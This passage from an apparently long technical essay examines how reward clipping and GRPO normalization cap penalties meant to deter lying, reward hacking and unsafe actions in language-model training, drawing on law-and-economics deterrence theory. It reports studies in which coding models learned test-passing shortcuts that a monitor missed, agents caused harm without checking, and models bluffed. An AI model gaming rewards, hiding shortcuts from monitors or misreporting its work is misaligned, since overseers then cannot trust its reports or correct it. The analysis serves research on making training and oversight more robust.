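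*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division because it would have cancelled part of the method's design. The method trains agents to answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in on the relevant detail. Each question comes with up to three versions of a photograph that differ only in that detail, such as whether a woman is holding up a smartphone, a calculator or a television remote. An agent that always guesses "smartphone" can be right about only one of the three.

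The program samples a group of answers for each version and compares them only with each other. It multiplies their advantages by a weight that is larger when the agent gets the other versions right, so that solving the whole set counts for more. All the answers in a group share the same weight, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove it. Lin and colleagues instead divide the advantages of the entire batch by one number, which preserves the weights.

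Dividing by each group's standard deviation would have cancelled the weight and turned their method back into ordinary GRPO on each version separately. A model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same data and rewards answered all versions correctly for 59.3 per cent of the test sets, compared with 63.3 per cent for their method. The weight rewards accuracy, not honesty, but the division would also cancel an honesty weight that applied equally to every answer in a group.

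### A test on probability forecasts

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, tested the division on forecasts, where a model should report the probability that the evidence supports. They trained a language model with 106 billion parameters to search a news archive and predict events such as policy decisions. They scored each forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe. For most of the training, the reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome.

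The division can spoil this property. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 per cent and the model samples two forecasts, 79 and 81 per cent.

| | Reward for 79% | Reward for 81% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −0.0882 | −0.0722 | 0.016 in favour of 81% |
| It stays dry | −1.2482 | −1.3122 | 0.064 in favour of 79% |

Dry weather is a quarter as likely as rain but makes the gap between the rewards four times as large, so the two cases balance exactly and training does not push the model away from 80 per cent. After the division, the two forecasts have advantages of 1 and −1 whether or not it rains. The higher forecast gets the advantage of 1 when it rains, which is four times out of five, so training pushes the model above 80 per cent. The same happens at any higher level, because rain remains more likely than not. As with the rarely caught lie, the division shrinks the occasional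 heavy loss that should have restrained the model.

Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, training acts as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the weather example, this turns 80 per cent into 94 per cent. The distortion disappears only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another.

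Ye and colleagues trained the whole model with and without the division. The division made the probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely came true. This fits the theory, since a model can identify the most likely outcome and still misstate its probability. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Because the experiment involved training the whole model both ways, it is more direct evidence than the calculations. But it concerns misstated confidence, so it doesn't show how much the division would increase deliberate lying.

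### When honesty is the gamble

In the coding example, honesty always gets a reward of 0, while the reward for lying is uncertain. The uncertainty is reversed in the tasks that Bottman and Oblomkov study, where a bluff always gets its reward *b* but an honest verdict gets *r* only with valid evidence. In those tasks, the division can favor honesty.

In one of their tasks, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. When it doesn't follow, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, or honestly say that it doesn't and list everything that does. Before reinforcement learning, 77 per cent of this model's lists were valid, so *p* is 0.77 in Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison of *pr* with *b*.

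They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 such puzzles and used them to calculate the average update for groups of eight. With the mean-centred advantage, the update began to favour honesty when *pr*/*b* was between 0.97 and 1, depending on how often the model bluffed. With the division, the threshold fell to about 0.77, where *r* equals *b*. The reward for a valid honest verdict would therefore need to be only slightly larger than the reward for a bluff, instead of about 30 per cent larger.

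They trace the shift to groups in which every honest attempt succeeds. If *r* is 1.01 and *b* is 1, the rewards in such a group differ by only 0.01, but dividing by the group's spread makes that difference count as much as a large one would. Groups in which an attempt fails have a much larger spread, so the division shrinks the loss. Normalizing therefore favours the gamble, because it usually succeeds, as lying does when a monitor catches one lie in five.

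If valid evidence were harder to find, the same arithmetic would discourage honesty. When honest attempts are rare and fewer than half succeed, the average advantage of an attempt is negative, and raising *r* cannot change that. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with the division, so the lower threshold is an untested prediction.

### When the division does little harm

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits a penalty most when lies are rare and usually go undetected, which is also when deterrence requires a large penalty. A monitor that catches most lies largely avoids this problem. For example, at a detection rate of 90 per cent, a lone lie in a group of eight has an average advantage of −2.12.

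The division also does little harm when a group contains only two reward values and the better answer always gets the higher one. It then changes how much each prompt contributes to training, but not which answer the update favours. *TAP* makes this point about reasoning problems that a program marks right or wrong. With a third reward, such as 0 for admitting ignorance, the division can favour the wrong behaviour.

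An effective penalty of one does not weaken a scheme with *λ* = 1, because its intended threshold is already 50 per cent. Che and colleagues give this as one reason why *TruthRL*, which subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, could reduce false answers with standard GRPO. *TruthRL*'s success therefore doesn't mean that a penalty of 9 would produce a threshold of 90 per cent.

For larger penalties, the threshold also holds if the model answers often enough and the groups are large. If the model answers 5 per cent of the time, a group of 256 has about 13 answers, and the update usually goes in the right direction. With groups of eight, there is only one answer in every two or three groups, and the penalty has almost no effect on the threshold.

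## Testing whether a limit binds

Whether clipping or normalization weakens a penalty in a given training run depends on the group size, the detection rate and how often the model lies. A designer may not know all of these in advance, but a penalty sweep can help. The designer trains the model several times, changing only the nominal penalty, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Following the penalty to the update

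The designer first lists every step between the written penalty and the update. For the coding agent, the monitor scores a report, and the program converts the score into a penalty and subtracts it from the task reward. The program may then clip or squash the total. Next it subtracts the group mean, and it may also divide by the standard deviation or clip the advantage. Finally, it applies ratio clipping and the KL term.

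The next step is to log the reward and advantage of every answer in each group that contains a penalized answer. Saved rewards are enough for a first test, because the designer can rerun the same code on them with a larger penalty, without any training. Suppose a group of four contains two honest admissions of failure, an undetected lie and a caught lie. The table shows what happens to the caught lie when the penalty rises from 6 to 24.

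| Training program | Reward, penalty of 6 | Reward, penalty of 24 | Advantage, penalty of 6 | Advantage, penalty of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred, no clipping | −5 | −23 | −4 | −17.5 |
| Mean-centred, rewards clipped to [−1, 1] | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, no clipping | −5 | −23 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

If the reward doesn't change, the limit is in the reward code. If the reward changes but the advantage doesn't, normalization is the likely cause.

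Only new training runs can show whether a higher penalty changes behaviour. The runs should use the same prompts, group size, learning rate, KL weight and number of steps, with several random seeds for each penalty. The designer should raise only the penalty, since multiplying every reward by the same number has no effect in standard GRPO.

### When behaviour doesn't change

A sweep can be flat even when no limit binds, because the larger penalty may still be too small. If the monitor catches only one lie in a hundred, for example, raising the penalty from 3 to 12 leaves lying profitable. In that case the logged advantages of caught lies grow with the penalty, and a large enough penalty should work.

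The designer needs a second, more reliable check on a sample of answers to tell whether detection is the problem, because the monitor's own log doesn't identify the lies it missed. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers trained a coding model with several monitors that penalized shortcuts, such as printing the expected test results instead of solving the problem. One monitor looked only at the words in the code. The model learned to write shortcuts that this monitor missed, most of them now without comments. By step 240 the monitor gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shortcuts again made up 46 per cent of the passing solutions in training. The penalty weight stayed at 10 throughout. The researchers could see the problem because a separate language model had labelled the solutions.

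The designer should also count the groups that contain no penalized answer, because the size of the penalty does not affect them. If the agent lies in 1 per cent of its reports and the monitor catches one lie in five, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of eight contain a caught lie. Averaging the advantages over all groups can hide a large change in those few groups.

### Larger penalties for rare accidents

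*TAP* reports a sweep in which larger penalties barely helped. Its benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 office and software tasks in which the user's request is harmless but the situation may contain a hidden hazard. In one task, the agent must delete three old tables of prices. Usually nothing depends on them, but sometimes they hold the only copy of 1,126 prices that managers entered later. The agent can find out by calling a checking tool, which lowers its reward. Across all tasks, a hazard is present in about 12 per cent of episodes.

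The experiment trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters using standard GRPO, in groups of 32 episodes. Further runs multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8. The table shows how often the agent caused harm in episodes that contained a hazard.

| Model | Before training | Standard GRPO | Negative rewards × 4 | Negative rewards × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
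| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

Even with the eightfold penalty, all three models caused more harm than before training. *TAP* does not give checking rates for these runs, but says the agents rarely checked before they acted and did not check more where harm fell. They still completed at least 96 per cent of the tasks that had no hazard.

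Standard GRPO's failure with the original penalty is unsurprising, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which acting directly earns 0.03 to 0.30 points more on average than the best safe approach. The original penalty therefore does not meet the deterrence condition. The eightfold penalty is the more informative test. In a typical task, where the original penalty is 0.7 and the hazard occurs one time in ten, it raises the expected penalty for acting directly by 0.49 points, enough to make checking the better choice.

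Normalization can still discourage checking. Suppose acting without checking earns 0.9 if all goes well and −0.7 if it causes a catastrophe, while checking first always earns 0.5. These values are close to the benchmark's medians. Suppose also that a hazard is present one time in ten, and that only one of the 32 episodes in a group includes a check.

| Negative rewards | Average reward for acting directly | Reward for checking | Average advantage of the check, all groups | Average advantage, groups with a catastrophe |
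|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| × 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| × 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

With the eightfold penalty, checking earns twice as much as acting directly, but its average advantage is still negative, so training makes it rarer. The cause is the 4 per cent of groups that contain no catastrophe. In those groups the check alone scores below the rest, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of −5.57, the lowest possible in a group of 32. With the mean-centred advantage, which omits that division, the check's average would be positive, at 0.24.

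In this example, the average advantage of checking becomes positive only when the penalty reaches about 18 times the original, which is more than *TAP* tried. If the hazard is present 8 per cent of the time instead of 10, no penalty is large enough. The calculation applies once checks have become rare. Before training, the agents avoided harm in 8 to 21 per cent of episodes with a hazard, so checks were probably more common at first.

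The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of the limit. Each result in the sweep comes from a single training run of 40 steps. That was long enough for standard GRPO to raise Gemma's harm rate by 20 points, but perhaps too short for a slower change in the other direction. Two of the three models were also prompted to make as few tool calls as possible, which discourages checking.

*TAP* also tested a method that keeps raising the penalty for harm while the agent's harm rate exceeds a set level. On SafeTask, the harm rate stayed between 97 and 99 per cent. On a second benchmark, about unauthorized actions, the harm rate was lower than under standard GRPO for Gemma (68 per cent, against 99) and OLMo (72 against 86), but higher for Qwen (91 against 86). Training on that benchmark included a hazard in 40 per cent of episodes and gave those episodes less weight to compensate. Almost every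 group therefore contained a hazard, which may be why the rising penalty had more effect there.

### A sweep in which the size of the penalty mattered

Jiang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems using GRPO with groups of eight solutions. A solution earned 1 point if it passed the visible tests, minus a weight multiplied by a monitor's score between 0 and 1. The monitor read the model's internal activity as the model wrote the code. Before this training, the monitor caught almost every shortcut that passed the tests, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest answers.

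Under the prompt's instructions, any program that passed the tests counted as a success, even one that simply printed the expected results, so these shortcuts were not lies to the user. Without that permission, the model took them in about 1 per cent of attempts.

A shortcut that the monitor scores 1 receives a reward of 1 minus the weight. The middle columns of the table show the advantages in a hypothetical group with one honest solution that passes, three honest failures and four shortcuts that pass. The last column shows the experimental results on new problems, averaged over steps 20 to 120.

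| Weight | Reward for a shortcut | Advantage of a shortcut | Advantage of an honest failure | Shortcuts among passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 82–85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | −0.90 | 0.54 | 2% |
| 10 | −9 | −1.00 | 0.94 | 3–5% |

At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut earns more than an honest failure. At 1 they earn the same, and at 2 the shortcut earns less. Cheating falls sharply over this range, as the deterrence condition predicts when detection is nearly certain and the gain is 1 point. Increasing the weight from 2 to 10 barely changes the advantages of shortcuts and does not clearly reduce cheating further.

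The runs at weights of 0.5 and 1 also included problems with a faulty test that only a shortcut could pass, but those at 2 did not. This makes the change in results between 1 and 2 harder to interpret, although the two sets of problems gave similar results at a weight of 10. With a second monitor, which read the model's internal response when it was asked whether it had been truthful, the rate fell more gradually, from 53 per cent at a weight of 0.5 to 39 per cent at 1 and about 4 per cent at 10.

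A designer who stopped training early could have mistaken slow progress for a binding limit. With the first monitor and a weight of 1, cheating had fallen to 7 per cent by step 120, and in six runs that continued it was zero between steps 260 and 360.

### Why the two sweeps differ

Both experiments divided by the group's standard deviation, so normalization alone cannot explain the difference. The size of the penalties cannot explain it either. An eightfold increase on SafeTask raises the median penalty from 0.7 to 5.6, on tasks where full completion earns 1 point before costs, whereas a weight of 2 was enough to suppress shortcuts in the coding experiment.

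| | SafeTask | Coding shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per group | 32 | 8 |
| How often the unwanted behaviour is penalized | About one time in eight | Almost always |
| Largest penalty, compared with 1 point for success | Typically 5.6 | 10 |
| KL term | None | Weight of 0.1 |
| Training steps | 40 | 120, some runs up to 360 |

The most likely explanation is how often the behaviour is penalized. The coding monitor caught nearly every shortcut, whereas acting directly on SafeTask is penalized only about one time in eight. The division weakens a penalty most when the behaviour usually goes unpunished.

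Two other differences could contribute. The coding runs were longer and used a learning rate 20 times as high, although they updated only a small set of added parameters. The safe alternative on SafeTask was also rare from the start, so training had few examples of it to reinforce.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations. Training on SafeTask with the eightfold penalty and the mean-centred advantage would show how much the division matters. Repeating the coding experiment with a monitor that reports only one shortcut in eight would show the effect of detection. If detection is the main cause, raising the weight to 10 should have much less effect with this monitor.

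### Penalties stated in a prompt

A developer can also write a penalty into the prompt, for example by telling a model that it loses 100 points for a wrong answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that they would earn 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for "I don't know" and lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, depending on the prompt, and asked them to maximize their expected reward. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

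Abstention stayed close to zero on school mathematics problems. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6 and 36 per cent of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 25, even a model with a 6 per cent error rate scores −0.56 on average, so it would have done better to decline every question. But on difficult science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 per cent without a penalty to 21 per cent with a penalty of 100.

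This result looks like a capped penalty because increasing the number changes little, but the cause is different. A penalty stated in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works only if the model has already learned to adjust its answers to stated stakes. There is no advantage to log and no update that clipping or normalization could weaken. A penalty in the reward function changes the parameters after the model has answered, whether or not the model knows the penalty exists, so a model that ignores a stated penalty of 100 may still respond strongly to a penalty of 2 in training.

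In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which still answered almost every question under stated penalties of up to 100. The researchers also asked the models how confident they were, then applied Chow's rule themselves, discarding answers whose confidence fell below the threshold. This improved every model's average score on a very hard exam, which suggests that the models did poorly not only for lack of information. GPT-5-mini's score relative to the size of the penalty rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

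The wording of a prompt can also make models abstain for reasons that have little to do with the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of four small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when they were given the probability that their answer was correct.

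A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to the stated penalty. The better test is again to change only that number in the prompt. Some larger models do respond, at least partly. Moon cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent all four still scored worse than if they had never answered.

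A developer can also combine the two methods by stating a penalty in the prompt and applying the same penalty in training. When Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a range of penalties, the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between separate models trained on one penalty each. Those runs used the mean-centred advantage, so division by the standard deviation cannot explain the model's weak response to the stated penalty.

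## What to do when the limit binds

Once a limit binds, raising the nominal penalty adds no deterrence. Under a cap, deterrence requires the detection probability *p* to exceed the gain from lying divided by the most that a caught liar can lose. A designer can raise *p* by catching more lies, reduce the gain by rewarding honesty more or unchecked claims less, or increase the possible loss by lowering the floor on rewards. Lawmakers have versions of all these remedies and can also use sanctions other than fines. If the cap comes from normalization, the designer can change how the program calculates advantages.

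### Catching more lies

A cap determines how good detection has to be. If the program clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a monitor that catches one lie in five must improve to catch more than half. The legal equivalent is more audits and inspections.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a way to make a limited number of checks go further. A cheap test accepts some solutions that cheat, and a reliable but more expensive test runs on a random share *p* of the accepted ones. If an accepted solution earns *a* and a cheat ought to earn *c*, the program gives a caught cheat *a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*. The average reward for cheating is then

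(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*[*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*] = *c*,

just as if the program had checked everything. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, a caught cheat gets −1 if the program checks half the solutions and −9 if it checks a tenth. This is Becker's exchange of severity for detection, and it stops at the cap. If no reward can fall below −1, the program has to check at least half.

The method also relies on advantages that are mean-centred but not divided by the group's standard deviation, because that division changes the average update. Bottman and Oblomkov report that in 33 of 39 runs, the direction of the mean-centred update at the start of training correctly predicted whether the audit design would suppress cheating. A designer can therefore compare designs before doing a full training run.

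More detection isn't always worth its cost. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) shows that when the maximum fine is very low, the best detection probability can rise with the fine. If offenders could lose only a penny, catching them would deter almost nobody, so the state should spend almost nothing on it. When they have more to lose, each arrest deters more, so more detection is worth funding. Becker's argument that the state can save money by raising the fine and detecting less applies only at higher fines.

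Suppose an offence does £1,000 of harm, people's possible gains are spread evenly over a range that extends beyond £1,000, and the cost of detection rises with the square of *p*. Setting the marginal benefit of detection equal to its marginal cost gives *p* = 1,000*F*/(*K* + *F*²), where *F* is the maximum fine and *K* is larger when detection is more expensive. The table uses *K* = 4 million.

| Maximum fine | Best detection probability | Expected fine |
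|---|---|---|
| £500 | 12% | £59 |
| £1,000 | 20% | £200 |
| £2,000 | 25% | £500 |
| £4,000 | 20% | £800 |
| £20,000 | 5% | £990 |

As the maximum fine increases, the best probability of detection rises until the expected fine is half the harm, then falls. The peak moves with other distributions of gains, and if large gains are rare enough, the best probability falls throughout. The expected fine always rises with the maximum fine.

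Garoupa counts offenders' gains as a benefit to society, as Becker did. Someone who wants to prevent every lie must still meet the deterrence condition, under which a lower cap always requires more detection. But Garoupa's result is a good reason to check how large the penalty for a caught lie can be before improving the monitor. If the program clips the penalty to −1 before adding it to a task reward of 1, a lie earns 0 even with a perfect monitor, the same as an honest admission of failure.

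### Reducing the gain from lying

A tax office can reduce the gain from cheating by making employers deduct tax from wages, which leaves workers less income to hide. Another approach is to give honest people more. *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an organization that awards a prize, such as a job, based on what candidates claim about themselves. The organization learns the truth about the winner afterwards but can take back only part of the prize's value.

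If the penalty can take back only 60 per cent of the prize, a liar who wins keeps 40 per cent. Weak candidates will then admit they are weak only if doing so gives them at least 40 per cent of the chance of winning that they would have by claiming to be strong. With many candidates, the best rule is to shortlist everyone whose claim exceeds a threshold, add a fraction of those below it, and pick the winner at random from the shortlist. The drawback is that the prize sometimes goes to a weak candidate.

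In training, the designer can raise the reward for honesty that the model can prove, or lower the reward for claims that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov tested how far this works. In their tasks, the reward is *b* for an uncheckable claim and *r* for an honest verdict with valid evidence, and *p* is the share of honest attempts that come with valid evidence before training. Honesty should persist through training if *pr*/*b* exceeds 1. For example, with *p* = 0.77 and a maximum reward of 1, the designer can set *r* to 1 and *b* to anything below 0.77, without using a penalty.

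The table gives their results for seven combinations of task and starting model. A run counts as collapsed if at most 20 per cent of its final verdicts were honest, and as surviving if at least 60 per cent were. In the mathematics task, unlike in the others, the claim that is always rewarded is "I don't know", so collapse means falsely claiming ignorance.

| Task and starting model | *p* | Highest *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | Lowest *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
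|---|---|---|---|
| Easier logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after extra training on valid proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder logic puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after the same extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Some runs survived below 1 because the model became better at finding evidence. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave an honest verdict a reward of *r* with probability *p*, whether or not the evidence was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model got no extra reward for improving.

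At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, all four runs with the checker ended between 68 and 85 per cent honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine such pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. A random reward with the right average is therefore a poor substitute for a real check, at least near the threshold.

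Runs just above the threshold can look like failures at first. Training rightly reinforces the verdict "correct" on correct programs, but this also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov call this effect *κ* and show that, to a first approximation, an update favours honesty only if the current value of *pr*/*b* exceeds 1 + *κ*. The effect fades once the model's verdicts on correct programs have settled. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder identified 66 per cent of buggy programs before training, none at step 30 and 39 per cent at step 100.

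These findings led them to a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The designer starts with a high ratio and a real checker, waits until the model's current success rate multiplied by the intended lower *r*/*b* exceeds 1, and then cuts the reward. On the harder puzzles, they first trained the model for 200 steps with rewards only for valid evidence, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the ratio to 0.92, calculated with the original success rate. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67 per cent and ended between 78 and 82. In three other runs that used the lower ratio from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended between 20 and 47.

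The collapsed models still encoded the answers internally. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of the original model and applied it to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked the two correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time.

This remedy works only when honest answers come with checkable evidence, and many do not. Above a certain ratio, the code models started to call correct programs buggy. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many entries in the table are based on a single run.

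### Giving the offender more to lose

Lawmakers can bar people from a dangerous activity unless they own a minimum amount of assets or carry insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. But it also excludes some people whose gain from the activity exceeds the expected harm.

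Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because people who can almost cover the harm already have nearly the right incentives. Excluding them prevents hardly any bad decisions but stops some worthwhile activity. A requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm if nobody took care.

Compulsory insurance lets people with modest means take part in risky activities. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law requires assets and cover totalling $1 million, they need about $909,000 of cover. At a fair price, this costs about $9,100, which leaves about $91,000 of their own money at stake.

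How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent and so reduce the expected harm by $1,000.

| | Saving on the premium | Saving on the person's own expected loss | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Insurance, and the insurer observes the precaution | $909 | $91 | $1,000 |
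| Insurance, and the insurer cannot observe it | $0 | $91 | $91 |

If the insurer can observe care and adjust the premium, the person gets the full benefit of a precaution and bears its full cost. Otherwise insurance slightly weakens their reason to take precautions, and Shavell shows that a plain asset requirement may then be better. Insurance requirements exclude some people too. Someone with $5,000 who would need about $1 million of cover could not afford the premium of about $10,000, even if the benefit of the activity, such as the use of a car, were worth $20,000 to them.

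Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, consider officials who might take bribes. Suppose a bribe is worth £10,000 and the employer catches one corrupt official in five. The threat of dismissal outweighs the bribe only if the job is worth over £50,000 more to the official than the next best one. A wage premium of a little over £2,000 a year could achieve this, since at 4 per cent interest a permanent payment of £2,000 a year is worth £50,000.

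A premium on its own stops working as retirement approaches, because the official has few payments left to lose. Becker and Stigler therefore propose that officials pay a sum when they join, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get an equivalent amount back as a pension unless the employer has dismissed them. This costs the employer little, but recruits without savings can't pay the entrance fee.

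In training, adding the same bonus to every answer has no effect, because the program subtracts the group's mean reward. Detected lies must lose reward relative to other answers, and the most direct way to do this is to lower the minimum reward. If an undetected lie receives a reward of 1 and an honest admission receives 0, lowering the minimum from −1 to −5 reduces the detection rate needed to deter lying from 50 to 17 per cent. But designers often clip rewards to keep training stable, so a lower minimum may require smaller updates.

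On a long task, the monitor can also end the episode, which works like dismissal because the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. The agent has less reward left to lose as the task nears its end, just as an official near retirement has less future salary to lose.

### Adding another sanction or another payer

After a fine has taken everything an offender owns, the state can still send them to prison. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) shows that a court should fine an offender as much as they can pay before adding any prison term, because prison costs society far more than a fine does.

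Suppose it takes a sanction worth £4,000 to deter a tax cheat who owns £2,000, and a month in prison is as bad for the cheat as losing £4,000. A £2,000 fine plus half a month in prison would be enough. If the court fined the cheat only £1,000, it would need three-quarters of a month in prison to deter equally well, and society would bear the cost of the extra week.

D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach (2021), in *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, question whether a moderate prison term should fill the gap. Under an assumption about offenders' gains that fits several common distributions, they find that the best term is either zero or the longest the law allows. Lengthening a short term adds punishment for the many people who still offend, but as terms grow, fewer people offend, so each further increase applies to fewer prisoners. The choice between the two matters because, by their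 figure, the American corrections system costs nearly $40,000 a year per detained person.

They also find that prison can be more useful against rich offenders than poor ones, if courts can see what people own. Large fines already deter most rich people, so the threat of prison would rarely have to be carried out. The conclusion reverses if people can hide their wealth, because the rich would pretend to be poor unless the total sanction for the poor were at least as heavy.

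The law can also use vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another causes, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident. A client who must cover a contractor's accidents has a reason to choose a careful contractor and supervise the work. The rise in toxic releases after the *Bestfoods* ruling suggests that removing a parent company's liability weakens prevention. However, the party made to pay needs some control over the one causing the harm, and may cut ties instead of supervising.

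Regulation in advance does not depend on whether the offender can pay, because an inspector can require the precaution before any harm occurs. But the inspector must be able to observe the precaution and know that it works. Shavell leaves direct regulation out of his model because he assumes that the state cannot observe care. For advanced AI, the larger obstacle is knowing which precautions would be sufficient. Weil doubts that anyone knows this yet.

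A training program can also apply a penalty after it has normalized the rewards. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for abstention in *TIAR*. They wanted to reward "I don't know" more when most of the model's attempts at a question were wrong, and less when most were right. Changing the reward itself also changed the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakened the advantages of correct answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. So they left the reward unchanged and added the adjustment to the advantage of each abstention.

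A designer could do the same for lies. When a lone lie in a group of eight has a one-in-five chance of being caught, its average normalized advantage is 1.59. Subtracting *d* from the advantage of each caught lie lowers that average by 0.2*d*, so a *d* just above 8 makes it negative. The group's standard deviation then no longer caps the penalty, but the designer has to choose its size by trial and error. In Pan and colleagues' single runs, an adjustment at full strength improved abstention slightly, but one at 0.3 of that strength made both abstention and accuracy collapse.

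In training, the counterpart of advance regulation is to rule out the lie. For example, the program could attach the test results to every report automatically, so that the coding agent would gain nothing from a false claim about them. This works only for facts that the program itself can record.

### Removing or moving the division

The simplest way to remove the limit caused by normalization is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This restores the original deterrence condition, but it makes the size of each update depend on the scale of the rewards. Prompts with heavy penalties can then dominate training unless the designer reduces the step size. If the reward code also clips penalties, that limit remains.

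*GDPO* (2026) keeps the division but applies it to each kind of reward separately. The program normalizes the task rewards within the group, does the same for the honesty rewards, adds the two and then normalizes across the whole batch. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a reward with a large spread can dominate if the program adds first. Adding first also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that standard GRPO gives two answers the same advantage if their totals are equal, so it would treat an honest answer worth 2 points like a dishonest one worth 5 with a penalty of 3.

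The table shows the results of both methods for the coding agent's group of four reports, with a penalty of 3. The values are from before the final normalization across the batch. In the last column, the designer multiplies the normalized honesty reward by 3.

| Report | Task reward | Honesty reward | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized separately | The same, with honesty weighted by 3 |
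|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success (two reports) | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| Honest admission of failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| False success, caught | 1 | −3 | −1.63 | −1.15 | −4.62 |

With equal weights, the caught lie and the honest admission score the same. Raising the nominal penalty would not change this, because the program divides the honesty reward by that reward's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. Normalizing the rewards separately without a weight can therefore make honesty training worse.

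The weight *w* takes over the job of the penalty. If a group contains one undetected lie, only the task reward varies and the lie's advantage is √(*G* − 1). If the monitor catches it, the honesty reward subtracts *w*√(*G* − 1). On average the lie's advantage is

(1 − *pw*)√(*G* − 1),

which is negative when *pw* > 1. This is the deterrence condition for a gain of 1, with the weight in place of the penalty, so a monitor that catches one lie in five needs a weight above 5. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalization is still an implicit way of weighting rewards, so updates for conflicting aims can interfere with each other. That is a fair criticism of a method meant to balance many aims, but here the designer wants to set the weight.

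### Letting the program adjust the penalty

A designer can set a maximum rate of harm and let the program find the penalty. After each batch, the program raises a multiplier on the penalty if the rate is above the limit and lowers it if the rate is below. This is a Lagrangian method, a way of maximizing something under a constraint. With it, the designer doesn't have to estimate the gain from lying. However, the program can count only the lies it detects, and if it adds the penalty before dividing by the standard deviation, the cap remains however large the multiplier becomes.

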